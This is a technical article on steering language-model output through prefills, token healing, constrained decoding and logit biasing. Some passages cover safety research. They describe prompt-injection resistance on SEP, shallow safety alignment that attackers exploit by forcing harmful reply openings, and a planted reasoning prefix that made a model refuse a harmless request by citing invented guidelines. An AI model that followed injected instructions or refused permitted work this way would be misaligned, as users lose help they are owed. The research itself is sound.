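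In English, ending the prefill on a complete word with no space after it is usually enough to avoid splitting a token. This is less reliable in Chinese and code. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven tokenizers and found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token. In code, between half and two-thirds of the boundaries after punctuation marks do, except with Gemma's tokenizer. The researchers then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the reply. When the supplied part ended on a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 94% of the time in Chinese and 88% in code. When it ended on a word or punctuation boundary inside a token, accuracy fell to 15% and 5%. Larger models did no better than small ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text,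 and so assign less probability to the correct continuation.

### Token healing and byte-level sampling

Token healing removes the last token of the prefix, then masks the logits at the next step so that the model can only choose tokens that begin with the removed text. For "http:", it deletes the colon and allows only the 34 tokens that start with one, and the model picks "://". This uses both the prefill and logit hooks, but only for one token.

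Token healing can fail because it goes back a fixed distance. German *Eigelb* (egg yolk) normally splits into "E", "igel" and "b", so a prefix ending in *Ei* (egg) stops inside the second token. Token healing removes "Ei" and requires the next token to start with "Ei", which rules out the "E" that begins the normal split.

Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, works from the characters instead. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, had traced the problem to conditioning on one particular tokenization of the prompt when the user had only specified its characters. The correct quantity is

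$$P(\text{completion} \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{P(\text{text starts with prefix} + \text{completion})}{P(\text{text starts with prefix})}$$

To sample a continuation of the prefix, ByteSampler lists the token sequences that cover the prefix and in which only the last token may run past its end. For "Hello wor", the list includes "Hello" followed by " world", " work" or " worth". It leaves out sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, because the list would otherwise be astronomically long. For byte-pair encoding, the most common type of tokenizer, checking adjacent pairs of tokens is enough to rule these out. ByteSampler then draws one sequence from the list according to the model's probability for each, and generation continues normally from there. On average, the whole correction takes less computation than one extra token. It is exact except for any probability that the model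 wrongly gives to the excluded sequences.

On English text cut off at random points, OLMo2-1B predicted the next character correctly 29% of the time with no correction, 72% with token healing and 82% with ByteSampler. Token healing reached 76% when it went back two tokens instead of one, and 75% when it went back four. In Xu and colleagues' repetition test, Qwen3-32B scored 100% in Chinese, German and code with ByteSampler, and 99%, 83% and 94% with token healing. A prefill needs the correction only once, at the end of the prefix, so there is no need to generate the entire reply byte by byte, which is possible but much slower.

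### A prefix in the visible answer

In a reasoning model's reply, the template puts the thinking in a block before the answer, and a prefix can go in either part. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block first, so the model has to answer without reasoning first. A developer who adds "The answer is:" to tidy up the output may have switched off the reasoning without meaning to. To leave the block open, the developer has to name the reasoning field as the one to continue.

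For models that don't reason first, an answer prefix can make a large difference to test scores. One way to score a multiple-choice test that takes little compute is to read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and take the highest. This fails if the model was about to write a sentence. For example, "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Across 14 benchmarks, the average gain ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B.

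Much of that gain comes from reading the answer at the right place. The prefix raised Gemma-2-9B's score on SciQ, a science test, from 31.8% to 98.3% without adding any scientific knowledge. An instruction in the prompt, used instead of the prefix, raised it to 98.1%. Averaged over all 14 benchmarks, the instruction alone gave Gemma-2-9B about 23 of the 26 points. For Ministral-8B, however, the instruction lowered the average by 4 points, while the prefix raised it slightly. The same prefix wording that helped Gemma-7B on most benchmarks also lowered its score on a test of moral decisions from 77.5% to 64.3%.

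### A prefix in the reasoning

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests short sentences placed inside the reasoning block. For example, if the user wants an itinerary without commas, the reasoning starts with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The experiments used three sizes of Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. On IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check, adding such a sentence raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 points over the plain prompt. Over a prompt that repeats the constraint as a reminder, which is a fairer baseline, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output gained 1.9 points.

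A second test, SEP, hides an unrelated instruction in the data the model is working on. The table gives the percentage of these instructions that each model correctly ignored.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning prefix | Reminder in prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 50.2 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
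| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 43.4 |

The prefix worked better than the reminder on two models, equally well on one and worse on QwQ-32B. Using both worked best every time, and performance on the main task barely changed.

The largest effect was on safety. With a plain prompt, the R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests in the XSTest benchmark. Starting their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals by more than 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered almost as many of the harmless questions, while the smallest showed a larger drop. A longer, more detailed safety text increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The sentence worked better at the start of the reasoning than in the middle or near the end, and changing "I" to "you" made little difference. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient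 and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a trained controller to write a steering phrase at every reasoning step, not only at the start.

A planted sentence can also make a model less useful. A developer at Concordance, the company behind the Quote engine, asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for a short fact about dogs and started the model's reasoning with "I should overtly deny the request". The model then reasoned at length about how to word a refusal. It wrote that it needed to give a dog fact, "but I can't do that". Its reply cited "certain guidelines" as the reason for declining, though the request had mentioned none. This was a single run, so it shows that such a refusal can happen but not how often.

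In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a false opening affects accuracy. They took a model's correct solution to a competition problem, cut the sentences that stated the final answer, and used the remainder as the first step of a new attempt. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 94.8% of the problems after the correct step and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

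This is a severe test, because the planted step reads like a nearly finished solution. On Liao and colleagues' own benchmark of faulty first steps, eight models lost at most 11.4%. Even so, a developer who puts a fact or a partial result in a reasoning prefix should make sure it's right, because the model often won't correct it. Other experiments test how well models can tell that they didn't write such text.

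Liao and colleagues also used the opening's influence on the rest of the reply, but without inserting text the model hadn't written. They had a model write 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with a second model, and completed only the most promising ones. This cut computation by up to 70% without lowering accuracy.

### First tokens and safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had worked largely by changing how replies begin. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the base Llama model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. For the base Gemma model, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models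 had learned from ordinary writing that a refusal usually follows such an apology.

Qi and colleagues then measured, token by token, how far the trained and base models' predictions differed over the same harmful answers. Most of the difference was in the first few positions. They attribute this to the training. People who write example replies don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings, so it has little chance to learn to recover from them. Attackers can exploit this dependence on the opening to obtain harmful output.

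They trained on examples that start badly and then turn into a refusal, which made the models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training schedule had an effect further into the reply. Between positions 20 and 100, it suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, averaged over three models. *SafeThinker* (2026) adds a defense that can recover partway through a reply.

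Some safety training that seemed to be missing may have been present but unused. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, inserting them deep inside a reply, and reading the network's internal activations there. Those activations clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer as the reply got longer. Activations at ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. Reasoning models have a related weakness. Research from 2025, summarized in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), found that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognize a harmful request and lean toward refusal for most of their reasoning, then lose that tendency just before the answer begins.

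### Choosing between a prefix, an instruction and a schema

If a program will parse the output, a schema is the right tool. This includes classification, for which Anthropic recommends a field that accepts only the valid labels. A developer who combines a schema with a prefix has to advance the grammar past the prefix before generation begins.

An instruction suits requirements that apply to the whole reply, such as tone or length, and it's the only one of the three that every service accepts. It's also the easiest to test and, judging by Gemma-2-9B's scores, may bring most of the benefit. A prefix is worth the extra work when the first words must be exact, when the developer wants to read a label's probability at a known position, or when the model follows instructions poorly, as base models do. Reminders that developers used to insert as prefills during long conversations can go in the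 user's turn instead.

Several symptoms suggest that the prefix is at fault:

- The first generated characters are slightly wrong, with an extra space, a missing character or an odd synonym. The prefix probably ends inside a token.
- The model gives one of the prefix's own tokens a very low probability. The forward pass computes these scores anyway, and a sharp drop shows where the wording stops resembling anything the model would write.
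- The model repeats the prefix, starts the reply over or ends it at once. The template may have closed the turn.
- A reasoning model answers immediately and gets harder questions wrong. The prefix has probably closed the reasoning block.
- Refusals of harmless requests rise, or one multiple-choice label becomes more common whatever the question. The prefix is pushing the content of the answer as well as its form, and a shorter or more neutral wording may fix it.

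## Before sampling: ruling out tokens to enforce a format

A response prefill can make a reply start with a brace, but the model may still produce invalid JSON ten tokens later. To enforce a format throughout the reply, a controller has to mask the logits at every step. This is called constrained decoding, and its best-known use is the structured output that hosted services offer. According to *llg go brrr*, an article by the developers of the open-source constrained decoding library LLGuidance, OpenAI brought the method into the mainstream with a schema option in August 2024 and had switched to LLGuidance by May 2025.

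### From a format to a mask

Suppose a program asks whether 91 is prime and can read only two replies, `{"prime": true}` and `{"prime": false}`. One regular expression describes both:

```
\{"prime": (true|false)\}
```

Before generation starts, the controller compiles this expression into a finite-state machine, which is a fixed set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a character. A text fits the format if its characters trace a path from the start state to an accepting state. The controller then repeats the same few operations for each token:

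```
machine = compile(format)
state   = machine.start
repeat:
    allowed = every token whose characters the machine can follow from state
    if state is accepting: add the end marker to allowed
    if allowed is empty: stop and report an error
    set all other logits to minus infinity
    token = sample(softmax(logits / temperature))
    state = machine.advance(state, token)
until token is the end marker
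```

After the colon, the machine allows only a space and then "t" or "f". The tokens " true", " false" and " t" all pass, as does a lone space, because each can still be extended into a valid reply. " True" fails at its second character. If the vocabulary has a single token for " true}", that passes too, although it covers both the value and the closing brace. After the closing brace, the machine is in an accepting state and only the end marker is allowed. The model can't stop earlier, because the controller allows the end marker only in an accepting state.

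A finite-state machine can't track unlimited nesting, such as lists inside lists to any depth, because it would need a new state for each level. Such formats need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to each other and to themselves. For instance, a value may be a list, and a list contains values. The parser keeps a stack of the rules it has entered but not finished. A JSON schema can compile to either form, depending on whether it allows unlimited nesting. The loop is the same in both cases, and as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out, it works with greedy decoding, top-k sampling or any other way of choosing from the remaining tokens.

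### How XGrammar and llguidance compute masks quickly

The slow part of that loop is finding the allowed tokens. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a simple program would run the parser on each of them at every step.

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) does most of this work in advance. If a reply is partway through a JSON string, the token "cat" is valid whatever surrounds the string. A token made of a quotation mark and a closing square bracket ends the string and then a list, so it is valid only if the string is inside a list, which the engine must check on the stack. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens depend on the stack. XGrammar also works out beforehand which characters can follow each rule, which settles all but 120 of them. It stores the answers for every token except those 120, in one list per position in the grammar, and looks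 them up during generation. These and other optimizations cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018.

XGrammar also keeps the stacks from recent steps, so it can return to an earlier place in the grammar just by moving a pointer. This makes it a good match for a controller that backtracks.

llguidance, the library that OpenAI adopted, computes its masks mostly during generation. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first characters share a branch. If no valid text can continue with "q", it skips the whole branch of tokens that start with "q". A fast first stage, the lexer, groups characters into units such as numbers and strings, and LLGuidance reports that the slower parser takes part in only 0.1% to 1% of token checks.

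Work done in advance on a grammar saves time only if the engine uses that grammar again. When an agent has access to many tools, each request may need a new grammar because it may list different tools. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, drew 500 tools at random for each of 100 requests. No two requests had the same grammar, but 96% of the smaller structures inside the grammars had occurred before. XGrammar-2 stores and reuses these structures. On a set of function-calling tasks, it compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000.

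### Skipping text that the format dictates

In the example with 91, the model chooses only between "true" and "false". The format fixes the rest of the text, so the engine can append `{"prime":` without sampling and process it in a single forward pass. If a schema has long field names, fixed text may make up most of the reply.

Dictated text can cause the same problem as a prefix that ends inside a token, so LLGuidance's code applies token healing wherever dictated text meets free text. It removes every token that might have merged with the text that follows, rather than always removing one. On an engine that can't append tokens, the library has to force the dictated tokens one at a time with a mask.

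### Why masking changes what the model would have written

A mask removes invalid tokens at each position and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Over a whole reply, however, it can reverse which of two valid replies is more likely.

Suppose a model starts its reply with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. Without a mask, it would go on to a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The mask allows both tokens because both can lead to valid text, so 90% of the masked replies still start with A. In those replies, the mask forces a valid ending, which the model would otherwise have produced only 1% of the time.

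Now let the model write freely and keep only the valid replies. Valid replies that start with A have probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The share that starts with A is

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.09} \approx 9.1\%$$

Masking is a local method, since it rescales the probabilities at each position separately. Keeping only valid replies is global conditioning, which rescales the probabilities of complete texts. To get the global result one token at a time, a controller would have to sample from

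$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{valid}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; c(y_{\le t})}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; c(y_{<t}, v)}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, left to continue freely, ends up with a valid text. Here $c$ is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call this quantity expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect replaces it with 1 wherever any valid continuation exists, however unlikely. The true value is usually out of reach, because it is a sum over all possible continuations, and the network's probabilities depend on the entire text before each token.

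Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a mask. They then applied a grammar that allowed any five-digit binary string starting with 1, but only 00000 among strings starting with 0. With the mask, the output ended in 1 only 30% of the time, because the model often chose 0 as its first digit, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that for a hypothetical model that gives all 17 permitted strings the same probability, masking would produce 00000 half the time instead of once in 17.

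Speculative decoding does not correct the distortion. It reproduces its target distribution exactly, and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that with a grammar mask, this target is the distorted distribution.

Global conditioning isn't always what a developer wants, though. Suppose A is instead "Yes", B is "No", and only one-word replies are valid. The model favors "Yes" by nine to one but almost always adds an explanation after it, while it usually stops after "No". Conditioning on one-word replies would then return "No" 91% of the time, even though the explanation doesn't change the answer. The mask returns "Yes" 90% of the time, which is closer to how likely the model is to give each answer when its format is unrestricted. Correcting the mask's distortion makes sense when a low chance of a valid ending shows that the opening was a mistake, as with the string 00000,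 but does damage when the chance is low only because the model tends to present that answer in another format.

### Rejection and grammar-aligned decoding

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the controller generates complete replies without a mask and discards the invalid ones. In the A and B example, 9.9% of replies are valid, so finding one takes about ten attempts. A long reply in a strict format could take millions of attempts.

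Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and learns from its own samples. After each reply, it uses the probability that the mask removed at each step to lower its estimate of $c$ for every prefix of that reply. In their illustration, the first digit 0 has probability 0.45. After sampling 00000, the algorithm has found that all valid text starting with 0 has a combined probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so it practically never starts with 0 again. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them with enough samples.

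On program synthesis and sentence parsing, ASAp often produced outputs that were more likely under the model than those produced by masking. But it needs many samples, and for a single reply it is the same as masking. Its estimates also apply to only one prompt, so the method suits someone who wants many outputs for the same prompt.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, accept some distortion in return for less repeated computation after a rejection, using a technique borrowed from speculative decoding.

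### Sequential Monte Carlo steering

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt is "The Fed says" and no word may have more than five letters. One continuation produced with masking is "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The model was about to write "mortgage". Masking allowed the first five letters because they break no rule, and by the time it blocked the sixth, no good continuation was left.

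Their remedy is to write several versions of the reply in parallel and move effort to the ones that are going well. The versions are called particles. Each round has three operations:

1. Extend every particle by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by $Z$, the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens before the mask rescaled them.
3. Resample, which means drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to weight, so that heavy particles are copied and light ones tend to disappear.

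With ten particles in the A and B example, on average nine start with A and one with B. If the ending is a single token, $Z$ at the next step is 0.01 for each A particle and 0.9 for the B particle. The nine A particles have a combined weight of 0.09 against 0.9 for B, so A keeps 9.1% of the total, the same as the global answer.

The example also shows how the method can fail. The chance that none of the ten particles starts with B is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. In that case, all ten start with A and have equal weights, and resampling can't bring back an opening that no particle contains. More particles make this less likely, but each one needs its own forward passes. The engine can still run them as one batch, and particles copied from the same parent can share its KV cache.

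Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, also base the weights on checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing an unfinished program on a test case. They used ten particles. On a task of writing SQL database queries, Llama 3.1 8B got 53.1% right without constraints and 55.9% with a grammar mask. Adding weights that correct for the mask raised this to 59.7%, and adding resampling and a check that each column belongs to a table in the query raised it to 62.0%.

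By contrast, when the model had to turn a description of a plan into a formal goal, the mask raised accuracy only from 6.3% to 8.6%, and the weight correction had no significant effect. The full method, which also simulated the plan, reached 41.9%. For data science code, Loula and colleagues used no grammar because Llama 3 70B already wrote valid Python, and running the unfinished code helped raise accuracy from 21.3% to 40.7%. They call the gains from correcting the mask's bias modest compared with those from the other parts of the method. Most of the improvement on these two tasks came from information about the content that a grammar doesn't contain.

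### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

A grammar engine can compute a mask quickly because it has access to the rules. If the only checker is a function that accepts or rejects a text, such as one in a chemistry library, masking requires calling it for every token in the vocabulary.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. They draw a token from the model's own distribution and check only that one. If it fails, they remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under a full mask. The model's first choices are valid at most steps, so the method typically checks two or three tokens instead of 100,000. On a set of pattern-matching tasks, full masking took 6.91 seconds per reply and this method took 0.13, with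 no loss of accuracy.

Without a full mask, the controller doesn't know $Z$, which it needs for the particle weights. The algorithm gets an estimate by continuing to draw until it finds a second valid token:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1 - \psi_0}{n + 1}$$

Here $\psi_0$ is the combined probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and $n$ is the total number of rejections in both rounds. The estimate can be far off in a single case but is correct on average. Suppose after A, one invalid token has probability 0.99 and one valid token has 0.01. In 99% of cases the estimate is 0.005, and in the remaining 1% it is 0.5 or, very rarely, 1. The average is exactly 0.01, the probability of the valid token.

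The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on Lipkin and colleagues' five tasks, with the seconds per example in brackets. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, or its instruction-tuned version in some tasks. The last column gives results with five particles.

| Task | No constraint | Constraint only | Constraint with weight correction and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 0.53 (0.8) | 0.57 (1.1) | 0.61 (5.3) |
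| JSON that fits a schema | 0.68 (2.4) | 0.78 (3.8) | 0.90 (10.5) |
| Formal planning goals | 0.03 (1.1) | 0.18 (0.8) | 0.53 (2.6) |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.15 (0.5) | 0.57 (0.6) | 0.57 (1.5) |
| Pattern matching | 0.57 (0.1) | 0.99 (0.1) | 0.99 (0.4) |

Constrained JSON fit its schema only 78% of the time because the checker in this experiment could detect only some schema violations before the document was complete, so the model could begin a document that had no valid completion. For molecules and patterns, the checker rejected every text that had no valid continuation, and the correction added nothing. This suggests that the correction is most valuable when the checker is incomplete. A developer whose JSON schema compiles fully into a grammar already has valid output, and would use the correction only to get a better choice among valid texts.

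Plain rejection is also competitive on some tasks. Drawing ten unconstrained replies and discarding the invalid ones scored 0.60 on SQL in 2.8 seconds, nearly matching the corrected method in about half the time. On planning goals, where valid replies are rare, it scored only 0.21.

Developers who can train the model can also adapt it to a grammar, so that the mask has less to remove. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved masked greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average, and on two of the tasks it matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo and a related sampling method that generated ten times as much text. Generating a reply takes no more compute than before, but a new grammar may need new training.

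For most applications, it is sensible to start by describing the format in the prompt, which raises the probability of valid text, and recording $Z$ at each step. If $Z$ stays close to 1, the mask is hardly changing anything, so there is little to correct. A sudden drop shows where the format rules out text the model was likely to produce.

### Does a required format make reasoning worse?

Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues started a long debate in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which compared free-text answers with answers in JSON and other formats. On reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics and joining the last letters of several words, requiring a format lowered accuracy, and stricter formats tended to lower it more. On classification tasks, the format often made no difference or helped.

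The order of the fields explains part of the loss. The paper reports that in the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON replies all put the answer field before the reasoning field. Because a model writes from left to right, it generated the answer first, and the reasoning couldn't affect it.

Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind the constrained decoding library Outlines, replied later that year in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts for free and structured answers had differed, and that the structured ones hadn't told the model enough about the required format. Kurt repeated three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with matching prompts and a format that put the reasoning first. Structured answers scored slightly higher on each, with 78% against 77% on school mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The margins are small and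 dottxt sells structured generation, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that JSON itself prevents a model from reasoning.

JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark built around some 10,000 real schemas, included the same three kinds of task and found gains of 3 to 4 points with the Guidance library on Llama 3.1 8B. This result also comes from people who build such tools, since one co-author, Michal Moskal, is a developer of AICI. Loula, Lipkin and their colleagues measured gains too, but those matter less here because a reply in SQL or molecule notation can't be right if it breaks the format.

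Another 2025 paper, *CRANE*, supports a narrower form of the original worry. Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues argue that a grammar which admits only final answers stops a model from writing the intermediate text it uses to compute them. Their method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the formal expressions. On two tests of symbolic reasoning, it beat both fully constrained and unconstrained generation by up to 10 points.

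These results are consistent with each other if the harm comes from giving the model no space to reason before it answers, or from a prompt that doesn't match the format. A schema with only an `answer` field leaves no such space, but starting with a `reasoning` field restores most of it. A smaller harm may remain, because the model has to escape every quotation mark and line break inside a JSON string, which is awkward for code. Most of these experiments used models that don't reason in a separate block before they reply. For models that do, a schema that applies only to the visible answer doesn't constrain the reasoning.

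### Free reasoning with a constrained answer

The simplest way to separate reasoning from formatting is to put a `reasoning` field first in the schema. A developer can also make two calls, one that solves the problem in free text and one that copies the result into the schema. This doubles the number of requests, and the second call can introduce copying errors.

The third way is to switch the mask on partway through the reply. XGrammar-2's TagDispatch feature scans the output for particular strings, or tags. Until a tag appears, the model can write anything. When the model writes the tag that opens a call to a weather tool, for example, the engine switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments, then lets the model write freely again after the call. A single grammar could describe all of this, but with 100 tags it took 15.5 seconds to compile, compared with 2.0 seconds for TagDispatch.

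The guarantee covers only what follows a tag. If the model never writes one, the engine never applies the grammar, and the program receives free text. The model may also write a tag while only discussing the tool, and the engine then forces it to complete an unwanted call. Using a special token as the tag, or a string that wouldn't occur in ordinary prose, prevents most of these accidental calls. If a reply must contain an answer, the controller needs another rule, such as forcing the tag once the reasoning reaches a set length.

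### How constrained output fails

Grammar engines have bugs. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect output. Li and colleagues found that llguidance in one version of SGLang caused Qwen3-0.6B to return empty replies and Llama 3.1 8B to drift from English into other languages during tool calls. Both reports come from developers of competing tools and concern particular versions, but a program that receives constrained output should still parse and validate it with separate code.

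If the checker is incomplete, the controller can reach a dead end where no token is allowed, and llguidance then stops the request with an error. A complete grammar always allows some continuation, but it may be one to which the model assigns a very low probability. A typical symptom is a reply that fills up with spaces or line breaks. JSON permits any amount of whitespace between its parts, so if the mask blocks the text the model would have written, whitespace can repeatedly be the most probable option left. A grammar that permits at most one space in those places prevents this.

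A mask can prevent the model from ending its reply too early, but it doesn't change the limit on the reply's length. If the engine reaches that limit before the structure is complete, it stops there and returns invalid JSON, even in a system meant to guarantee valid JSON. The program should check why generation stopped before it parses the output. Adding the missing brackets afterwards is risky because the repaired text will parse even though some of its content is missing.

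Limiting the length of each field helps control the length of the whole reply. These limits used to be computationally demanding, since a string of up to 1,000 characters could need a separate state for each character count, but XGrammar-2 compresses these repetitions. The limits can also cut text off mid-sentence, because once a string reaches its maximum length, the mask allows only the closing quotation mark.

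The hardest failure to notice is a reply in the correct format with false content. Dong and colleagues report that XGrammar raised the share of function calls with correct syntax from 62% to 100%, but this figure doesn't measure whether the arguments were right. In Loula and colleagues' SQL task, the grammar ensured that each column name existed somewhere in the database, but the model could still write a query for a column that wasn't in the table it named.

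Sometimes the format causes the error. If a schema requires a date of birth and the source document doesn't give one, the mask rules out "unknown" and every other honest reply, so the model has to make up a date, which will look like the real ones. Without a mask, the model might have replied that the document contained no date, and the program would at least have failed visibly. The schema should therefore allow an empty value for anything that may be missing, and include a category such as "none of these" in every list of labels.

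## Before sampling: shifting probabilities toward wanted behaviour

A mask works when a program can determine which tokens are allowed. No list of allowed tokens can define a polite tone or an easy reading level, because almost every token can appear in both polite and rude text. For qualities like these, a controller at hook 2 raises some logits and lowers others but keeps every token possible.

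### What a fixed bias does

The simplest version is the fixed logit bias that some hosted services offer. A bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$ at every position, so a token with probability $p$ ends up with

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1 - p + p\,e^b}$$

In the example with 91, "no" had a probability of 0.20 after "Answer:". A bias of 2 multiplies its odds by 7.4, which raises its probability to about 0.65. A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, but a token with a probability of 0.0001 still rises only to about 0.015.

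Even a bias of 5 may be too much. If the token has a probability of 0.0001 at every position, that bias makes it appear about seven times in a 500-token reply. The developer needs a bias of 9.2 to give it a 50% chance at the one position where it belongs. The same bias would raise a token with a probability of 0.20 to 0.9996. Temperature also changes the effect of a bias. If the engine divides the logits by a temperature of 0.5 after adding the bias, a bias of 2 adds 4 to the scaled logit.

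Fixed biases are useful for small, closed sets of tokens, such as the labels of a classifier or a few hesitation words in a model's reasoning, but they control meaning poorly. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) computes token scores from labelled text, and "Thanks", "Thank" and " thanks" are three separate tokens that all score as typical of polite requests. A bias on one misses the other two. If a developer suppresses a word, its synonyms take over most of its probability. Many tokens are also only pieces of words, and a bias on a piece affects every word that contains it.

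Context is a harder problem because harmless words can appear often in toxic text. In An and colleagues' data, "her" has the sixth-highest score for toxic text, and "black" is in the top 50. Toxic comments in that dataset often target women and Black people. A controller that lowered those words' logits everywhere would make it harder for the model to write about either group.

### Scores from labelled text

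An and colleagues' method, SWAI, spreads a small bias over many tokens. It first counts how often each token occurs in text with the wanted quality and in text without it. The token's score is

$$z(v) = \frac{\log \text{odds}_{\text{target}}(v) - \log \text{odds}_{\text{other}}(v)}{\sqrt{1/n_{\text{target}}(v) + 1/n_{\text{other}}(v)}}$$

where $n$ is the token's count in each set of texts, with a small amount added for smoothing, and the odds compare that count with the count of all other tokens. The denominator shrinks the scores of rare tokens, for which a few chance occurrences could produce a large difference. During generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens at each step, finds the 50 with the highest scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. If those 50 tokens had half the probability before, they now have 82% of it. A token outside the top 100 gets no help, however typical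 it is of the target.

The table shows how often the output had the requested quality, according to GPT-4o. The reading-level and politeness results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and each task has three classes. DExperts, an older method, uses two extra models to adjust the logits.

| Task | Prompting | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | 37.1% | 35.1% | 84.5% |
| Politeness | 56.7% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
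| Toxicity | 50.3% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

Three human annotators recognized the intended reading level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones, less often than GPT-4o did. An and colleagues also shuffled the scores among the tokens, which cut accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the table for advanced text cut accuracy on elementary text from 91.7% to 9.5%. The effect therefore comes from the scores and not from disturbing the logits in general. This also means a table built from harmful text would steer a model toward harm.

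The comparison with prompting is less informative because An and colleagues used base models, which have had no training in following instructions. The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a chat model would respond to a request for simple language. On toxicity, SWAI led in accuracy, but its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of target cases found, was 0.552, against 0.585 for DExperts.

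Accuracy on reading level was 64.7% with a bias strength of 1.0, peaked at 1.5 and fell at 2.0 and 2.5, where the bias began to favor typical words that didn't fit the sentence. The effect on fluency depended on the task. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, was lower than with prompting on reading level, but on politeness it rose from 18.6 to 25.9.

### Proxy tuning

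SWAI's score for a token never changes, whatever the sentence is about. Proxy tuning computes new scores at every step by running two small models on the same text. One has had the training that the developer wants to imitate, and the other is the same model without it. The controller adds the difference between their logits to those of a large model:

$$u^{\text{new}} = u^{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(u^{\text{tuned}} - u^{\text{untuned}})$$

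*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) introduced the method with $\alpha = 1$, as an application of DExperts (2021), which combines a base model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert" in the same way.

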